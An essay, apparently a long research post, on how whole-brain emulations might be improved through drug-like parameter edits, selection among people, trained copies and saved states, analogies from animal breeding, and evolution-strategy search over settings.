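Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, gave 75 students four short texts to study and an exam the next day. The students who took methylphenidate before studying averaged 39.4 points out of 72, those who took it before the exam averaged 40.9, and those who took only placebos averaged 37.8. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance. But with about 25 students per group, the trial could also easily have missed an effect as small as the one Roberts and colleagues found, so it mainly rules out a large benefit.

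The drugs do not always have an obvious downside. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a pilot trial in men, found that methylphenidate improved memory a day after learning and caffeine improved sustained attention, and neither drug worsened performance on the other tests. Modafinil had no significant effect on any test. The review *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that such drugs are no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training.

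These results should carry over to an emulation that modelled the dopamine system well, at least for single doses. They are much weaker evidence about settings that no drug has changed. A useful drug has to reach the brain before the liver breaks it down, and it must not poison the patient, while an editor can alter any quantity in the model. Still, chemists have looked for mental stimulants for more than a century, and their best-known products make rested, healthy people only slightly better at some tasks.

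### What have antidepressants and altered genes achieved?

Drugs for depression have a somewhat larger average effect. Andrea Cipriani and colleagues (2018) combined 522 trials covering more than 116,000 participants and found that all 21 antidepressants they studied worked better than placebo. The average effect was about 0.3 on the scale that Roberts and colleagues used.

That average covers very different responses. Marc Stone and colleagues (2022) analysed the individual results of more than 73,000 people in trials that drug companies had submitted to the American drug regulator. The drugs beat placebo by an average of 1.75 points on a 52-point depression scale. But they estimated that about 15 per cent of patients improved substantially in a way they would not have on placebo, while the rest gained little from the drug itself.

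Treating an illness may be easier than improving a healthy person. A contributor to *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement*, an online discussion, compares iodine supplements to repairing a broken part in a machine. The repair can make the machine run much better, but it doesn't show that anyone could improve one that already works. If depression is partly a fault of this kind, antidepressant trials are better evidence about helping a depressed emulation than about cheering up a contented one.

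Brian Knutson and colleagues (1998) gave 51 healthy volunteers either the antidepressant paroxetine or a placebo for four weeks. Those on paroxetine reported less hostility and fewer other negative feelings, but not more positive ones. They also cooperated more when they solved a puzzle with a partner. The trial was small, but it suggests that changing one transmitter system can make a healthy person easier to work with. An employer of emulations might value that more than a slightly better memory.

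Genetic engineers have made larger changes in mice. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues described mice with extra copies of a gene for NR2B, a subunit of the NMDA receptor. This receptor helps synapses to strengthen when the cells on both sides are active, and it stays open longer when it contains NR2B. The extra copies were active mainly in the forebrain, so the change resembled a global edit restricted to one part of the brain. The mice learned to find a hidden platform in a pool sooner than ordinary mice. They were also better at remembering an object they had seen up to three days before, but this advantage had disappeared after a week.

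In 2001 Feng Wei and colleagues found that mice with the same alteration reacted more strongly to lasting pain after an irritant was injected into a paw, though they responded normally to brief pain. Synapses that process pain also strengthen with use, so extra NR2B affected them too. An editor might avoid this side effect by leaving out the regions most involved in pain, or by not simulating an injured body. But nobody would have known to check for it from the learning tests alone, and detecting side effects is a problem in its own right.

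Changing a single setting noticeably improved several kinds of learning in the mice, but people might not gain as much. A laboratory mouse has simple tasks and lives for about two years, whereas a person has to keep decades of memories usable, and a setting that helps new memories form might disturb old ones.

### Why does a higher dose often make things worse?

Many of these effects follow an inverted U, in which performance improves as the dose rises, peaks, and then worsens. Susheel Vijayraghavan and colleagues (2007) observed this in single neurons of monkeys that were remembering where a light had appeared. Each neuron fired most for one location. A small amount of a chemical that stimulates D1 dopamine receptors made the neurons respond less to other locations, which made the memory signal clearer. A larger amount also suppressed the response to the preferred location, and the signal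 disappeared.

A simple formula shows what this implies for an editor. Let x be a person's present setting, x* the setting that is best for a task, and k a number that determines how quickly performance falls away from the peak P*:

P = P* − k(x − x*)²

If the person is a distance g below the best setting, raising it by an amount d changes performance by

k × d × (2g − d)

The change helps if d is less than 2g and helps most when d equals g, where the gain is kg². With k and g both equal to 1, raising the setting by 1 gains 1 point, raising it by 2 gains nothing, and raising it by 3 loses 3 points. With the same k, someone who starts 0.1 below the peak can gain at most 0.01 points. Real curves are less regular, but the person who starts nearest the peak will generally gain least and be easiest to harm.

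This fits some of the evidence. *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use*, a review, reports that stimulants most help people who performed poorly to begin with. In a small brain-imaging study, Venkata Mattay and colleagues (2003) compared people with different versions of the COMT gene, whose enzyme removes dopamine in the front of the brain. Amphetamine made that region work more efficiently in people whose enzyme removes dopamine quickly. People whose enzyme works slowly probably had more dopamine already, and for them amphetamine did not help with easier memory tasks and worsened performance on the hardest one.

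Bowman and colleagues similarly found that participants who gained the most value per move on placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while those who gained the least tended to rise above it. The study had only 40 participants, so the exact size of this reversal is uncertain.

The best dose also depends on the task. Roberts and colleagues used the highest dose from each study partly because earlier research had found different best doses for different mental abilities. An editor who found the ideal dopamine setting for remembering names might have to change it for planning a journey. An emulation could switch settings at the start of each task much more easily than a person could change medication, but somebody would first have to find the right setting for each task.

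### Why would one edit affect two people differently?

The inverted U explains some differences between people by where they start on the same curve. Brains can also produce the same behaviour with quite different settings. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) studied a circuit that moves part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Its cells fire in a repeating sequence. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, each with a different combination of cell properties and synapse strengths.

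About 450,000 versions, or 2 per cent, produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals. Some of these had almost indistinguishable activity despite very different settings. A strong synapse in one version might make up for a cell that fires less readily. So someone who saw only the rhythm could not have inferred the settings, and most settings had no single correct value.

If an editor multiplies the same conductance by 1.1 in two such circuits, the change may be harmless in one, because other parts compensate, but may stop the rhythm in the other. Rachel Grashow, Ted Brookings and Eve Marder (2009) tested a version of this with living crab neurons connected by computer-controlled artificial synapses. They varied two settings and then added serotonin or a second drug. On average, both drugs made the circuits alternate faster and more dependably, but circuits with some combinations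 of settings slowed down instead. They suggest that this may help explain why a medicine that works for most people has an unusual effect on a few.

A human brain has many settings that could compensate for one another, so two people who behave alike may still respond differently to an edit. Psychological tests might not predict these differences. Bowman and colleagues gave participants several standard tests of memory and reaction time, and the scores did not predict how the drugs would affect each person's performance on the knapsack problems. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine act in similar ways, yet the people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other.

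This is a serious difficulty for doctors, who treat many different patients with the same drug, but it matters less to someone who owns a million copies of one engineer. The copies start out identical, so an edit that helps the first will help the rest, at least until their experiences make them diverge. Shulman points out that some improvements may depend on the peculiarities of the person they were developed on, while others may work for unrelated emulations. The drug trials suggest that the first kind could be quite common. An edit with an average effect close to zero across people might still be worth making to one person whom the owner intended to copy many times.

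### How well can a computer model a drug today?

Researchers have already applied drug-like edits to very coarse computer models of the human brain. In 2018 Gustavo Deco and colleagues modelled the effects of LSD, a psychedelic that acts largely through the serotonin 2A receptor. Their model divided the brain into 90 regions. They estimated the connections between regions from MRI scans and took the density of the receptor in each region from a different kind of scan.

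To represent the drug, they made each region respond more strongly to its inputs, in proportion to its receptor density. They adjusted a single number, which set the overall strength of this effect, until the model's activity resembled brain scans of volunteers who had taken LSD. Shuffling the receptor densities among the regions made the match worse, which suggests that the location of the receptors matters. Morten Kringelbach and colleagues (2020) extended this approach to psilocybin and added the release of serotonin from the brainstem.

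One of these regions represents well over a hundred million neurons. The models reproduce statistical patterns in brain scans, such as which regions tend to become active together. They have no perceptions for the drug to distort and cannot report its effects. They also describe an average brain, so they cannot predict whether LSD would frighten a particular person.

Shiu's fly model instead simulates individual neurons, but no known drug has an effect equivalent to changing its constant w. No existing model combines a whole brain, individual cells, realistic receptors and behaviour that a drug could alter in a recognizable way. For now, living brains provide nearly all the evidence about what a receptor edit would do to a mind.

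### Would evolution already have made any easy improvement?

If stronger GABA receptors helped people think, a mutation could have strengthened them long ago. Yudkowsky (1996) stated this as a general rule in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Gwern Branwen uses the rule in *The Algernon Argument* to explain why most pills meant to improve thinking disappoint.

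The argument applies especially well to global parameter changes, because genes can make them easily. A mutation that raises production of one receptor will strengthen that receptor's effect wherever it occurs. Such changes must have arisen many times, and those that helped their carriers have more surviving children should have spread.

Bostrom and Sandberg turned the rule into a practical test in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), which they updated with van der Merwe in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021). The test is to ask of any proposed improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They accept three kinds of answer. The conditions of life may have changed since our ancestors evolved, evolution may have been unable to produce the trait, or people may value the trait even though it did not increase the number of descendants. If none of these applies, the improvement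 probably has a hidden drawback.

Even without such an explanation, some small gains should be possible. A commenter in the discussion *Evolution's attempted blackmail of me* argues that a small random change to the brain's parameters should help about half of people, assuming they are not exactly at the peak. This holds on the inverted-U curve, where a small increase helps a person below the peak and a small decrease helps a person above it. But if evolution has kept most people close to the peak, their possible gain is tiny. Larger gains become possible when the peak has moved, because the emulation lives under different conditions or because its owner wants something different from it.

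*Energy* is the most obvious change in conditions. Bostrom and colleagues note that the brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. For people who were often short of food, the benefits of a more active brain might not have justified the extra energy it used. An emulation needs electricity but does not have to find food. So an editor might look for settings that evolved to be low because this saved energy.

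An editor could make synapses more reliable. When a spike arrives, many synapses in the cortex usually fail to release any transmitter, and some neuroscientists think this saves energy. An emulation doesn't need to save the brain's energy, but there may be other reasons for the low release rate. If the editor raised the probability of release everywhere, synapses would also run short of transmitter sooner during a rapid series of spikes, which would change how circuits respond over time. The edit may also require more computing power, because some simulation software needs more when neurons fire more often.

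An opaque editor gains much less from escaping the limit on *birth size*. A newborn's head has to fit through the birth canal, which limited how large the human brain could become. An emulation doesn't have this limit, but multiplying a setting adds no neurons, and anyone adding them would have to decide how to connect them to a brain that had already formed.

*Ancestral conditions* offer better prospects. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that hunter-gatherers had to notice predators and enemies at the edge of their vision and seldom needed to concentrate on a page of text for hours. An emulated accountant could safely be less alert to movement at the edge of its vision. Stimulants already seem to shift attention in this direction. But the knapsack experiment is a warning, because its participants became both more persistent and less systematic.

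Sleep is an example of why an editor would need to know why a trait exists. Bostrom and colleagues are cautious about drugs that reduce sleep because it has important functions that scientists do not fully understand. If its main purpose is to clear waste from the brain or save energy, an emulation could do without it. If sleep also sorts the day's memories, an emulation that never slept might become worse at its job within a week. The owner would then have to let it sleep, but could shorten the wait by running it faster during that time.

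Evolution also had limits that an editor does not share. It is slow. Bostrom and colleagues cite a calculation that a mutation with a 0.1 per cent advantage needs 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, so some mildly useful mutations may still be rare. Evolution also cannot easily reach an improvement that requires several settings to change together when each change alone is harmful, although an automated search might find one.

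An editor could also change settings at particular times. One version of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease in later life but seems to protect children from diarrhoea. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people might one day keep its early benefits and switch it off afterwards. An editor could similarly raise an emulation's rate of learning for a month of training, then lower it before work began so that the new skills were less likely to fade or change. The mice, by contrast, had extra NR2B all the time, whether or not they were learning.

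The third kind of answer, that people want something evolution did not favour, probably gives an editor the most room. Bostrom and colleagues use contraceptives as an example, because people value control over when they have children, but genes for having fewer children do not spread. Evolution had no reason to make people content with repetitive work, immune to homesickness or happy most of the time. The argument that any simple improvement must already have evolved therefore applies with less force to these traits, if it applies at all. The paroxetine trial, in which healthy volunteers became less hostile, is consistent with this.

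Unpleasant feelings are still useful. Worry makes people check their figures, and boredom makes them abandon an approach that isn't working. An owner who reduced both might get a cheerful emulation that overlooked its mistakes. The owner might accept that in a receptionist but not in an auditor.

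## How much could be gained by choosing among people and copies?

An owner who wants a cheerful, careful auditor could scan an accountant who already enjoys the work and catches mistakes, instead of editing an emulation to have those traits. The owner could do this without understanding how cheerfulness works or changing any receptors. Selection needs only candidates who differ and a test that ranks them by something close to what the owner wants.

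The owner can first choose whose brain to scan, then train many copies of that person and keep the one that learns best. Finally, the owner can search that copy's saved states for the moment when it was working best.

### What the best of n candidates is worth

Suppose that a trait follows the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that fits human height fairly well. Statisticians measure distance along the curve in standard deviations, and about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. Let e(n) be how far above the average the best of n random candidates will lie, on average. It has no simple exact formula, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation for up to 100 million candidates:

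e(n) ≈ (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴

The owner sees only test scores, which may be a poor guide to the trait. Let r be the correlation between the two, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. If both follow normal curves, someone who scores z standard deviations above average on the test will be, on average, r × z standard deviations above average in the trait. The rest of a high score comes from luck or from abilities the owner doesn't need. The expected gain from picking the top scorer is therefore r × e(n).

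| Candidates | Gain with a perfect test | Gain when r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 billion | 6.4 | 3.2 |

The last row uses a figure from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The gain from adding candidates shrinks quickly. With a perfect test, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 adds 1.7 standard deviations, while going from a million to 10 billion adds only 1.6.

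A better test can help far more than a larger pool of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, raising r, the correlation between test scores and the trait, from 0.5 to 0.75 gains as much as testing a million people with the original test. A perfect test would need only 12 candidates to match the best of 1,000 at r = 0.5, according to a table from the University of Washington.

The top scorer will seldom be the person with the most of the trait. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that if the correlation between score and trait is below 1, the two are less likely to be the same person as the pool grows. This isn't a problem for an owner who only wants somebody much better than average.

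### Which people to scan

Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one human. He thinks ems would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He also expects them to tend to be conscientious, agreeable, married, religious and early risers, because he thinks such people are more productive. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, reports that he expects a few hundred to a thousand people to supply all the variety the em economy needs.

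If owners could test 10 billion people and scan the top 1,000, they would be taking one person in 10 million. On a normal curve, everyone they chose would score at least 5.2 standard deviations above average, which is 178 on an IQ scale.

Nobody knows whether the normal curve holds that far out. It describes traits that result from many small, independent influences, and a single rare mutation or an extraordinary childhood might outweigh all of these. Test publishers usually calibrate intelligence tests on a few thousand people, few or none of whom will be even 4 standard deviations above average. The curve may also underestimate how many extreme people there are. Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis (2012) looked at the output of more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found many more extreme performers than a normal curve would predict. But output also depends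 on luck, fame and good colleagues, and a scan copies none of these. An emulation of a billionaire might be only a capable manager if the fortune came largely from being in the right business at the right time.

The test is an even bigger worry than the curve. Many exams have a maximum score and cannot rank the people who reach it. Rare errors also matter more as the cut-off rises. If one candidate in a million obtained the answers beforehand, 10,000 cheats would compete for the 1,000 places.

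The pool would probably be much smaller than 10 billion. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to be of people at the peak of their careers. He expects later scans to include younger people because they learn better. If one person in 10,000 agreed to be scanned this way, the pool would be a million people, and the cut-off for the best 1,000 would be 3.1 standard deviations above the mean instead of 5.2.

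Owners would also have to decide what to test for. The economist Bryan Caplan argued at Econlib (2016) that they would copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Hanson predicts how ems will live by asking how ordinary humans behave in similar situations. Caplan thought most of Hanson's details were wrong because ems "heavily selected for docility" would not behave like ordinary humans. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, Caplan added that the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory answers that question.

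Caplan also argued that docile slaves are more profitable, because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them into obedience. Hanson quotes this in *My Caplan Turing Test*, on Overcoming Bias, and replies that docility doesn't seem to describe today's most productive workers. It also doesn't suit jobs in which people must be creative, take the initiative or persuade others.

Owners could probably get a good deal of both docility and initiative. If they ranked people by the sum of k unrelated traits, the chosen group's average on each trait would be its average on the total divided by √k. The top 1,000 of 10 billion people average 5.4 standard deviations above the mean on the total, so they would average 3.8 on each of two traits, or 2.7 on each of four. Docility and initiative may well conflict, in which case the group would average less on each. But Caplan and Hanson disagree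 about what employers would pay for, and neither's scenario requires a kind of person who doesn't already exist.

### Which trained copy to keep

Shulman proposes that an owner could improve a worker after the scan by making thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, teaching them by different methods and testing the results. The copies that did best would provide the template for the next "generation", and the owner would delete the others. Hanson likewise expects employers to want trainees who vary a lot and workers who vary little, since an employer can discard the failed trainees and copy the best one many times.

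Copies of one person differ less than people do. Geneticists often write the variation in a trait as

V(total) = V(genes) + V(environment)

and *Gene-environment interaction in programming hippocampal plasticity* explains that the first term on the right vanishes when every individual has the same genes. Researchers use this when they compare identical twins who grew up apart. Copies of an adult have even more in common than twins, because they share a childhood and every memory up to the moment of copying.

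Nobody knows how much copies of one person would differ after a year of different training. Suppose the standard deviation among copies were 0.3 of that among people. Choosing the top scorer from 1,000 copies would then gain about 1 human standard deviation with a perfect test, or about 0.5 with a test that had a correlation of 0.5 with the trait. The owner would also have to pay for training the 999 copies that were not kept.

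An owner can test emulations more reliably than human candidates by giving each of ten copies of a finalist a different version of an exam. The copies can all be equally rested, and none will have seen another version. Averaging the ten scores removes much of the luck, but it doesn't help if the exam measures the wrong ability.

If every round of Shulman's scheme gained 0.5, ten rounds would gain 5. The gains would probably shrink well before the tenth round, because most skills have limits and a template that has already learned the best methods has less left to learn. The template also grows older with each round. Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience, until within a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones. An owner could partly avoid this aging by keeping only the teaching method and using it on a fresh copy of the young original.

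Shulman would use the same approach to find copies with trustworthy motives. The owner would test a saved copy exhaustively and then use it only for short periods, so that its values had no time to change. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that evolution has long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams, and that selecting for even more loyalty would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

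### Which moment to save

People work much better at some moments than at others, because they get tired, distracted or bored. Shulman suggests saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the state in which it is most productive. When a short task comes up, the owner starts a copy from that state, lets it do the task and then deletes the copy. For longer jobs, the owner lets a copy read the background material, saves its state again and starts each part of the work from there. Shulman thinks this might multiply output "severalfold" on tasks that take less than about an hour.

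The owner can start copies from different saved states, give them all the same problem, and compare their answers, without knowing what alertness looks like in the brain.

Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work emulations do, at a half or a third of the usual cost. Much of this saving probably comes from avoiding time off rather than from choosing a good moment to copy. An emulation that works eight hours a day also needs computing power for the sixteen hours in which it sleeps, eats and relaxes. If rested copies do all the work instead, the owner gets three times as many working hours from the same computer. For emulations that work twelve hours a day, as Hanson expects, the factor is two. If the chosen state also got 30 per cent more done per hour, the factors would rise to 3.9 and 2.6.

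The best-of-n formula overstates the gain from choosing among one person's saved states. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a state at least every five subjective minutes, which would give about 70,000 waking states in a year. The formula puts the best of 70,000 at 4.3 standard deviations above the person's average. But a state saved at 10:05 is nearly the same as one saved at 10:00, so there are far fewer than 70,000 independent chances. Alertness also has a ceiling, and somebody who has slept well and likes the task may already be close to their best state.

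When a copy is deleted, anything it learned but didn't write down is lost. Owners would also need people who accept being copied and deleted many times a day, and people already differ in this trait too. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the traveller dies.

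### Breeding foxes without knowing their genes

Breeders have changed animals' behaviour for thousands of years while knowing nothing about brains or genes. Their results are the best evidence of how much selection can change a mind that nobody understands.

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. According to Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, he reasoned that behaviour is rooted in biology, so selecting tame animals should also change the hormones and brain chemicals behind tameness. His team didn't have to know which ones. They started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms, put a hand into each cage and bred the foxes that reacted with least fear. About 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females became parents in each generation, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in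 domesticated silver foxes*. The team also occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

By the sixth generation, some foxes, which the team called the "elite", were seeking out human company. Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev, writes in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* (Scientific American) that they made up 2 per cent of that generation and later about 70 per cent. The researchers transplanted embryos between mothers to check that the change was genetic.

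The title of that article is misleading, because the foxes were not wild. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes in captivity since the late 1800s. Visitors found these foxes unusually friendly. A promoter of the fur industry sent 65 pairs from the island to Russia in 1928. Lord and colleagues conclude that Belyaev was mostly selecting from differences that already existed, which would explain why the foxes changed so fast. When Belyaev tried wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

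The tame foxes became famous partly for traits that nobody had selected, such as white patches, curly tails and floppy ears. Many biologists took these as proof of a "domestication syndrome", in which selection for tameness also produces other traits. Lord and colleagues found white patches in 12 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 per cent and 1 per cent. Floppy ears that lasted past three weeks of age were very rare in both groups. White patches and floppy ears had already appeared in foxes in Canada before the selection began, and nobody has shown that the tamest individual foxes are the most likely to have any of these traits. Both groups descend from few animals, so chance alone could have produced large differences between them. Geneticists at the University of Illinois later confirmed that the foxes share the origins of other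 farm foxes, but also found that they are among the most genetically diverse captive populations, which makes chance a somewhat weaker explanation.

Other biologists still defend the link. *The domestication of the larynx* points out that selecting rats for tameness also changed their physiology and brain chemistry. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* offers a different cause. The dispute matters to someone choosing whom to emulate, because traits that go together in people would also go together in their emulations. An employer who picked the most obedient candidates might unknowingly pick the least curious ones too.

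### What did Tryon's maze test measure?

Starting in the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats in California for how well they learned a maze. His supervisor, Edward Tolman, had already published a first attempt (Innis 1992, *Tolman and Tryon*). Tryon's maze had 17 choice points and recorded errors automatically, so the experimenter's hopes could not bias the scores. He mated the rats that made the fewest errors with one another, and did the same with those that made the most. By 1935 he had completed twelve generations (Hamilton 1935). Graphs in Macmillan's *Selective breeding for “maze brightness” and “maze dullness” in rats* show that the scores of the "bright" and "dull" lines moved steadily apart.

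It is much less clear what Tryon had bred. Tryon (1939) suggested that a bright rat might have sharper senses, be better at linking particular cues to particular paths, or more readily form a general idea of the maze's direction. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, add that a rat could have solved the maze by memorizing a series of left and right turns, or by following the scent of earlier rats.

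In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues tested rats from Tryon's lines on a different problem. The rats learned a roundabout route to food, then found it blocked and had to choose among new paths, one of which led almost straight to where the food had been. Duvelle and Grieves report that about as many dull rats as bright ones took the shortcut. Most later attempts to repeat the experiment found no preference for the shortcut in rats of any kind, so this may not be a good test of ability either. Gizmodo mentions another study that found the dull rats were no less intelligent but didn't care about the task.

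Testers' expectations can also affect the scores. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave students ordinary rats and told them that some were bright and others dull. The students then recorded differences between the two groups, though these were small and barely statistically significant, according to *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, a list of the literature. Tryon used an automatic maze, so expectations probably don't explain his results, but they could bias someone who interviewed emulations.

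In a similar breeding project, Heron (1941) found that his maze had become too easy to separate the best rats from the good ones. In the fifteenth generation, he gave them a longer series of 32 trials, and the offspring of the rats he then chose made markedly fewer errors. His dull rats never did better than chance, so differences among their scores no longer reflected ability. An owner who kept choosing the best trained copy would likewise have to keep making the exam harder.

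### What breeding has that copying lacks

Copying has a clear advantage over breeding because a copy keeps everything, including what the original learned. A fox passes on only half its genes to each pup, and some of its tameness may have come from its upbringing, which pups don't inherit.

Yet breeding can go much further, because recombination gives each pup a new mixture of its parents' genes, and some pups are more extreme than either parent. Suppose that 100 genes affect tameness equally. A fox has two copies of each, and each copy has an even chance of being the helpful version. An average fox then has 100 helpful copies out of 200, with a standard deviation of about 7. A fox with all 200 would be about 14 standard deviations above average. No founding population would contain such a fox, but the helpful versions are all present among ordinary foxes, and breeders can bring them together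 over many generations.

By a rough calculation, ten generations of selective breeding would make the average fox almost 6 standard deviations tamer, provided that the variation did not run out. If tameness follows a normal curve, the tamest 5 per cent of males average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean and the tamest 20 per cent of females 1.4, so the parents together average about 1.7. If pups inherit a third of that advantage, the average rises by nearly 0.6 standard deviations each generation. Belyaev's team had 130 founders, and a breeder would have needed more than 100 million to find one fox that tame among them.

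Copies of one person all have the same genes, which have already shaped the brain, and they differ only through experience and edits. If one copy becomes an excellent tax lawyer and another an excellent negotiator, the owner cannot breed them to get one copy with both skills. Hanson makes this objection to Shulman's template scheme in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*. When copies adapt to different tasks, he writes, there may be "no easy way to merge their minds" into one that has all their adaptations. The copy with the best average across many tasks may be much worse at each task than the copy that specializes in it. A company that kept only one template would therefore lose most of what its other copies had learned.

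Work on artificial neural networks gives some reason to think merging may not be hopeless. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues (2023) trained copies of one network on different tasks, added up the changes training had made to each, and obtained a single network that could do several of the tasks fairly well. Nobody has tried merging brains of any kind. Copies of one person would share a starting point, as the networks did, but a brain stores new experience partly by growing and removing connections, and two copies might use the same synapse for unrelated memories.

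Biological people will go on having children, so owners could still benefit from new genetic combinations. But each generation takes about twenty years to grow up, and in that time emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 20,000 subjective years.

### How far selection reaches by itself

The gains depend heavily on how well the test predicts the trait the owner wants. If the two correlate at r = 0.5, the top 1,000 of a million volunteers would average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean in that trait. One round of choosing among trained copies might add another 0.5, bringing the result to 2.2, a level about one person in seventy already reaches. With a perfect test and 10 billion candidates, the owner would get the thousand most capable people alive. Working from rested states would then at least double the output of either group, but would not make anyone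 cleverer than they were at their best.

The gain from selection is a multiple of how much the candidates differ. If a trait is the same in all of them, selection can't improve it, however many candidates there are. Some people need little sleep, but everyone needs some, so an owner who searched all 10 billion candidates for a sleepless worker would find only short sleepers. The owner also wouldn't find anyone who could hold a hundred numbers in mind at a glance, or who cared only about one company's accounts.

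Repeated training is a partial exception. If an owner trained copies in surgery for two hundred subjective years, keeping the best of a thousand at each stage, the final copy might have skills that no human has ever had. But it would still have learned them with a human brain, and would probably be as bored by its two-hundredth year of surgery as anyone else would. A few people might never tire of the work. To turn a copy of anyone else into a surgeon who never got bored, the owner would have to create differences that neither birth nor experience supplies, by editing the copies before choosing among them.

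## How far could automated search for better settings go?

An editor can let a program try out settings. Suppose an emulation has fifty global parameters, such as the strength of each type of receptor, and the editor wants to try each one at its present level, 10 per cent lower and 10 per cent higher. This gives 3⁵⁰ combinations, or about 7 × 10²³. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take more than 20 billion years.

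Changing one setting at a time takes only 100 tests, since each of the 50 settings has two alternatives to its present level. But this misses changes that help only in combination, and in the simulated crab and lobster circuits, one setting could depend heavily on another. Testing every pair of settings takes 4,900 more tests, and every group of three takes another 156,800.

Search avoids most of this work by using earlier scores to choose later tests. How well it works depends largely on how many settings matter and how long each test takes.

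### An evolution strategy, step by step

One of the simplest methods is the evolution strategy, which dates from the 1960s. The parent is the current emulation, and θ is the list of its settings.

1. The program makes N copies of the parent and adds small random numbers to the settings of each. Copy i gets the settings θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is its own list of random numbers and σ determines how large the changes are.
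2. Every copy takes the same test.
3. The program calculates Zᵢ, the number of standard deviations by which copy i scored above or below the average for that round.
4. It adds up all the random changes, each multiplied by its Zᵢ, and moves the parent a short way in the resulting direction. The number α determines the length of the step:

θ(new) = θ + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

5. It deletes the copies and starts again from the new parent.

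The search moves the parent's settings towards those of copies that scored well and away from those of copies that scored badly. An owner who kept only the best copy would learn nothing from the others.

For example, suppose that there are only two settings and that, unknown to the editor, changing them by x and y gives a score of

15 + x + y − 2.5(x² + y²)

The parent scores 15, and the program makes four copies of it. The copy with both settings raised by 1 scores 12, the two with one setting raised and the other lowered each score 10, and the one with both lowered scores 8. All four score lower than the parent, so an editor looking for a better copy would give up. The program instead raises both settings, because the copy with both raised scored highest of the four. If it raises each by 0.2, the new parent scores 15.2.

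### When every variant is worse than its parent

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that this also happens in large networks. They trained a language model with seven billion parameters to solve small Sudoku puzzles, making 30 variants in each of 500 rounds and scoring them all on the same 800 puzzles. At first, many variants scored higher than the parent. Later almost none did, yet the parent kept improving. The same thing happened with arithmetic puzzles, and with a network of only 60,000 parameters that learned to recognize handwritten digits.

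With smaller random changes, some variants beat the parent, but the parent improved more slowly. Two nearly identical models may solve slightly different puzzles by chance, and when the changes are very small, these chance differences hide the ones that matter. Moving the parent only towards the best of the 30 variants also worked, but not as well as combining all 30.

An editor who found every variant of an emulation impaired might abandon a search that was working. If the editor continued, the search could succeed even though almost every mind it created was worse off than the original.

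### Why more settings slow the search, and when they don't

If a score depends on d settings, typically only about 1/√d of a random change to them lies along the direction that improves the score fastest. That is a tenth for 100 settings and one ten-millionth for 100 trillion connections. *Hyper-ES* (2026) gives this as a reason why evolution strategies work poorly in models with billions of parameters, where nearly every random change is almost at right angles to the useful direction.

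Combining many variants helps because their useful parts add up while the rest partly cancels out. Even so, Dailey and colleagues calculate that with 30 variants and seven billion parameters, each round moves the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in useful ones.

The harm this does depends on how strongly the score reacts to those other directions. If accidents of testing are ignored and the random changes are small, their formula for the expected improvement in one round reduces to

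gain ≈ αG − α²C/(2N)

Here G is how steeply the score rises in the best direction, and C is the sum of how sharply the score curves downward in each direction. With the best choice of α, the gain is NG²/(2C). If k settings contribute equally to C, doubling k halves the gain, and the owner needs twice as many variants to get the same gain as before. Settings that don't affect the score add nothing to C, so searching a billion settings of which only 1,000 matter should be about as fast as searching those 1,000 alone.

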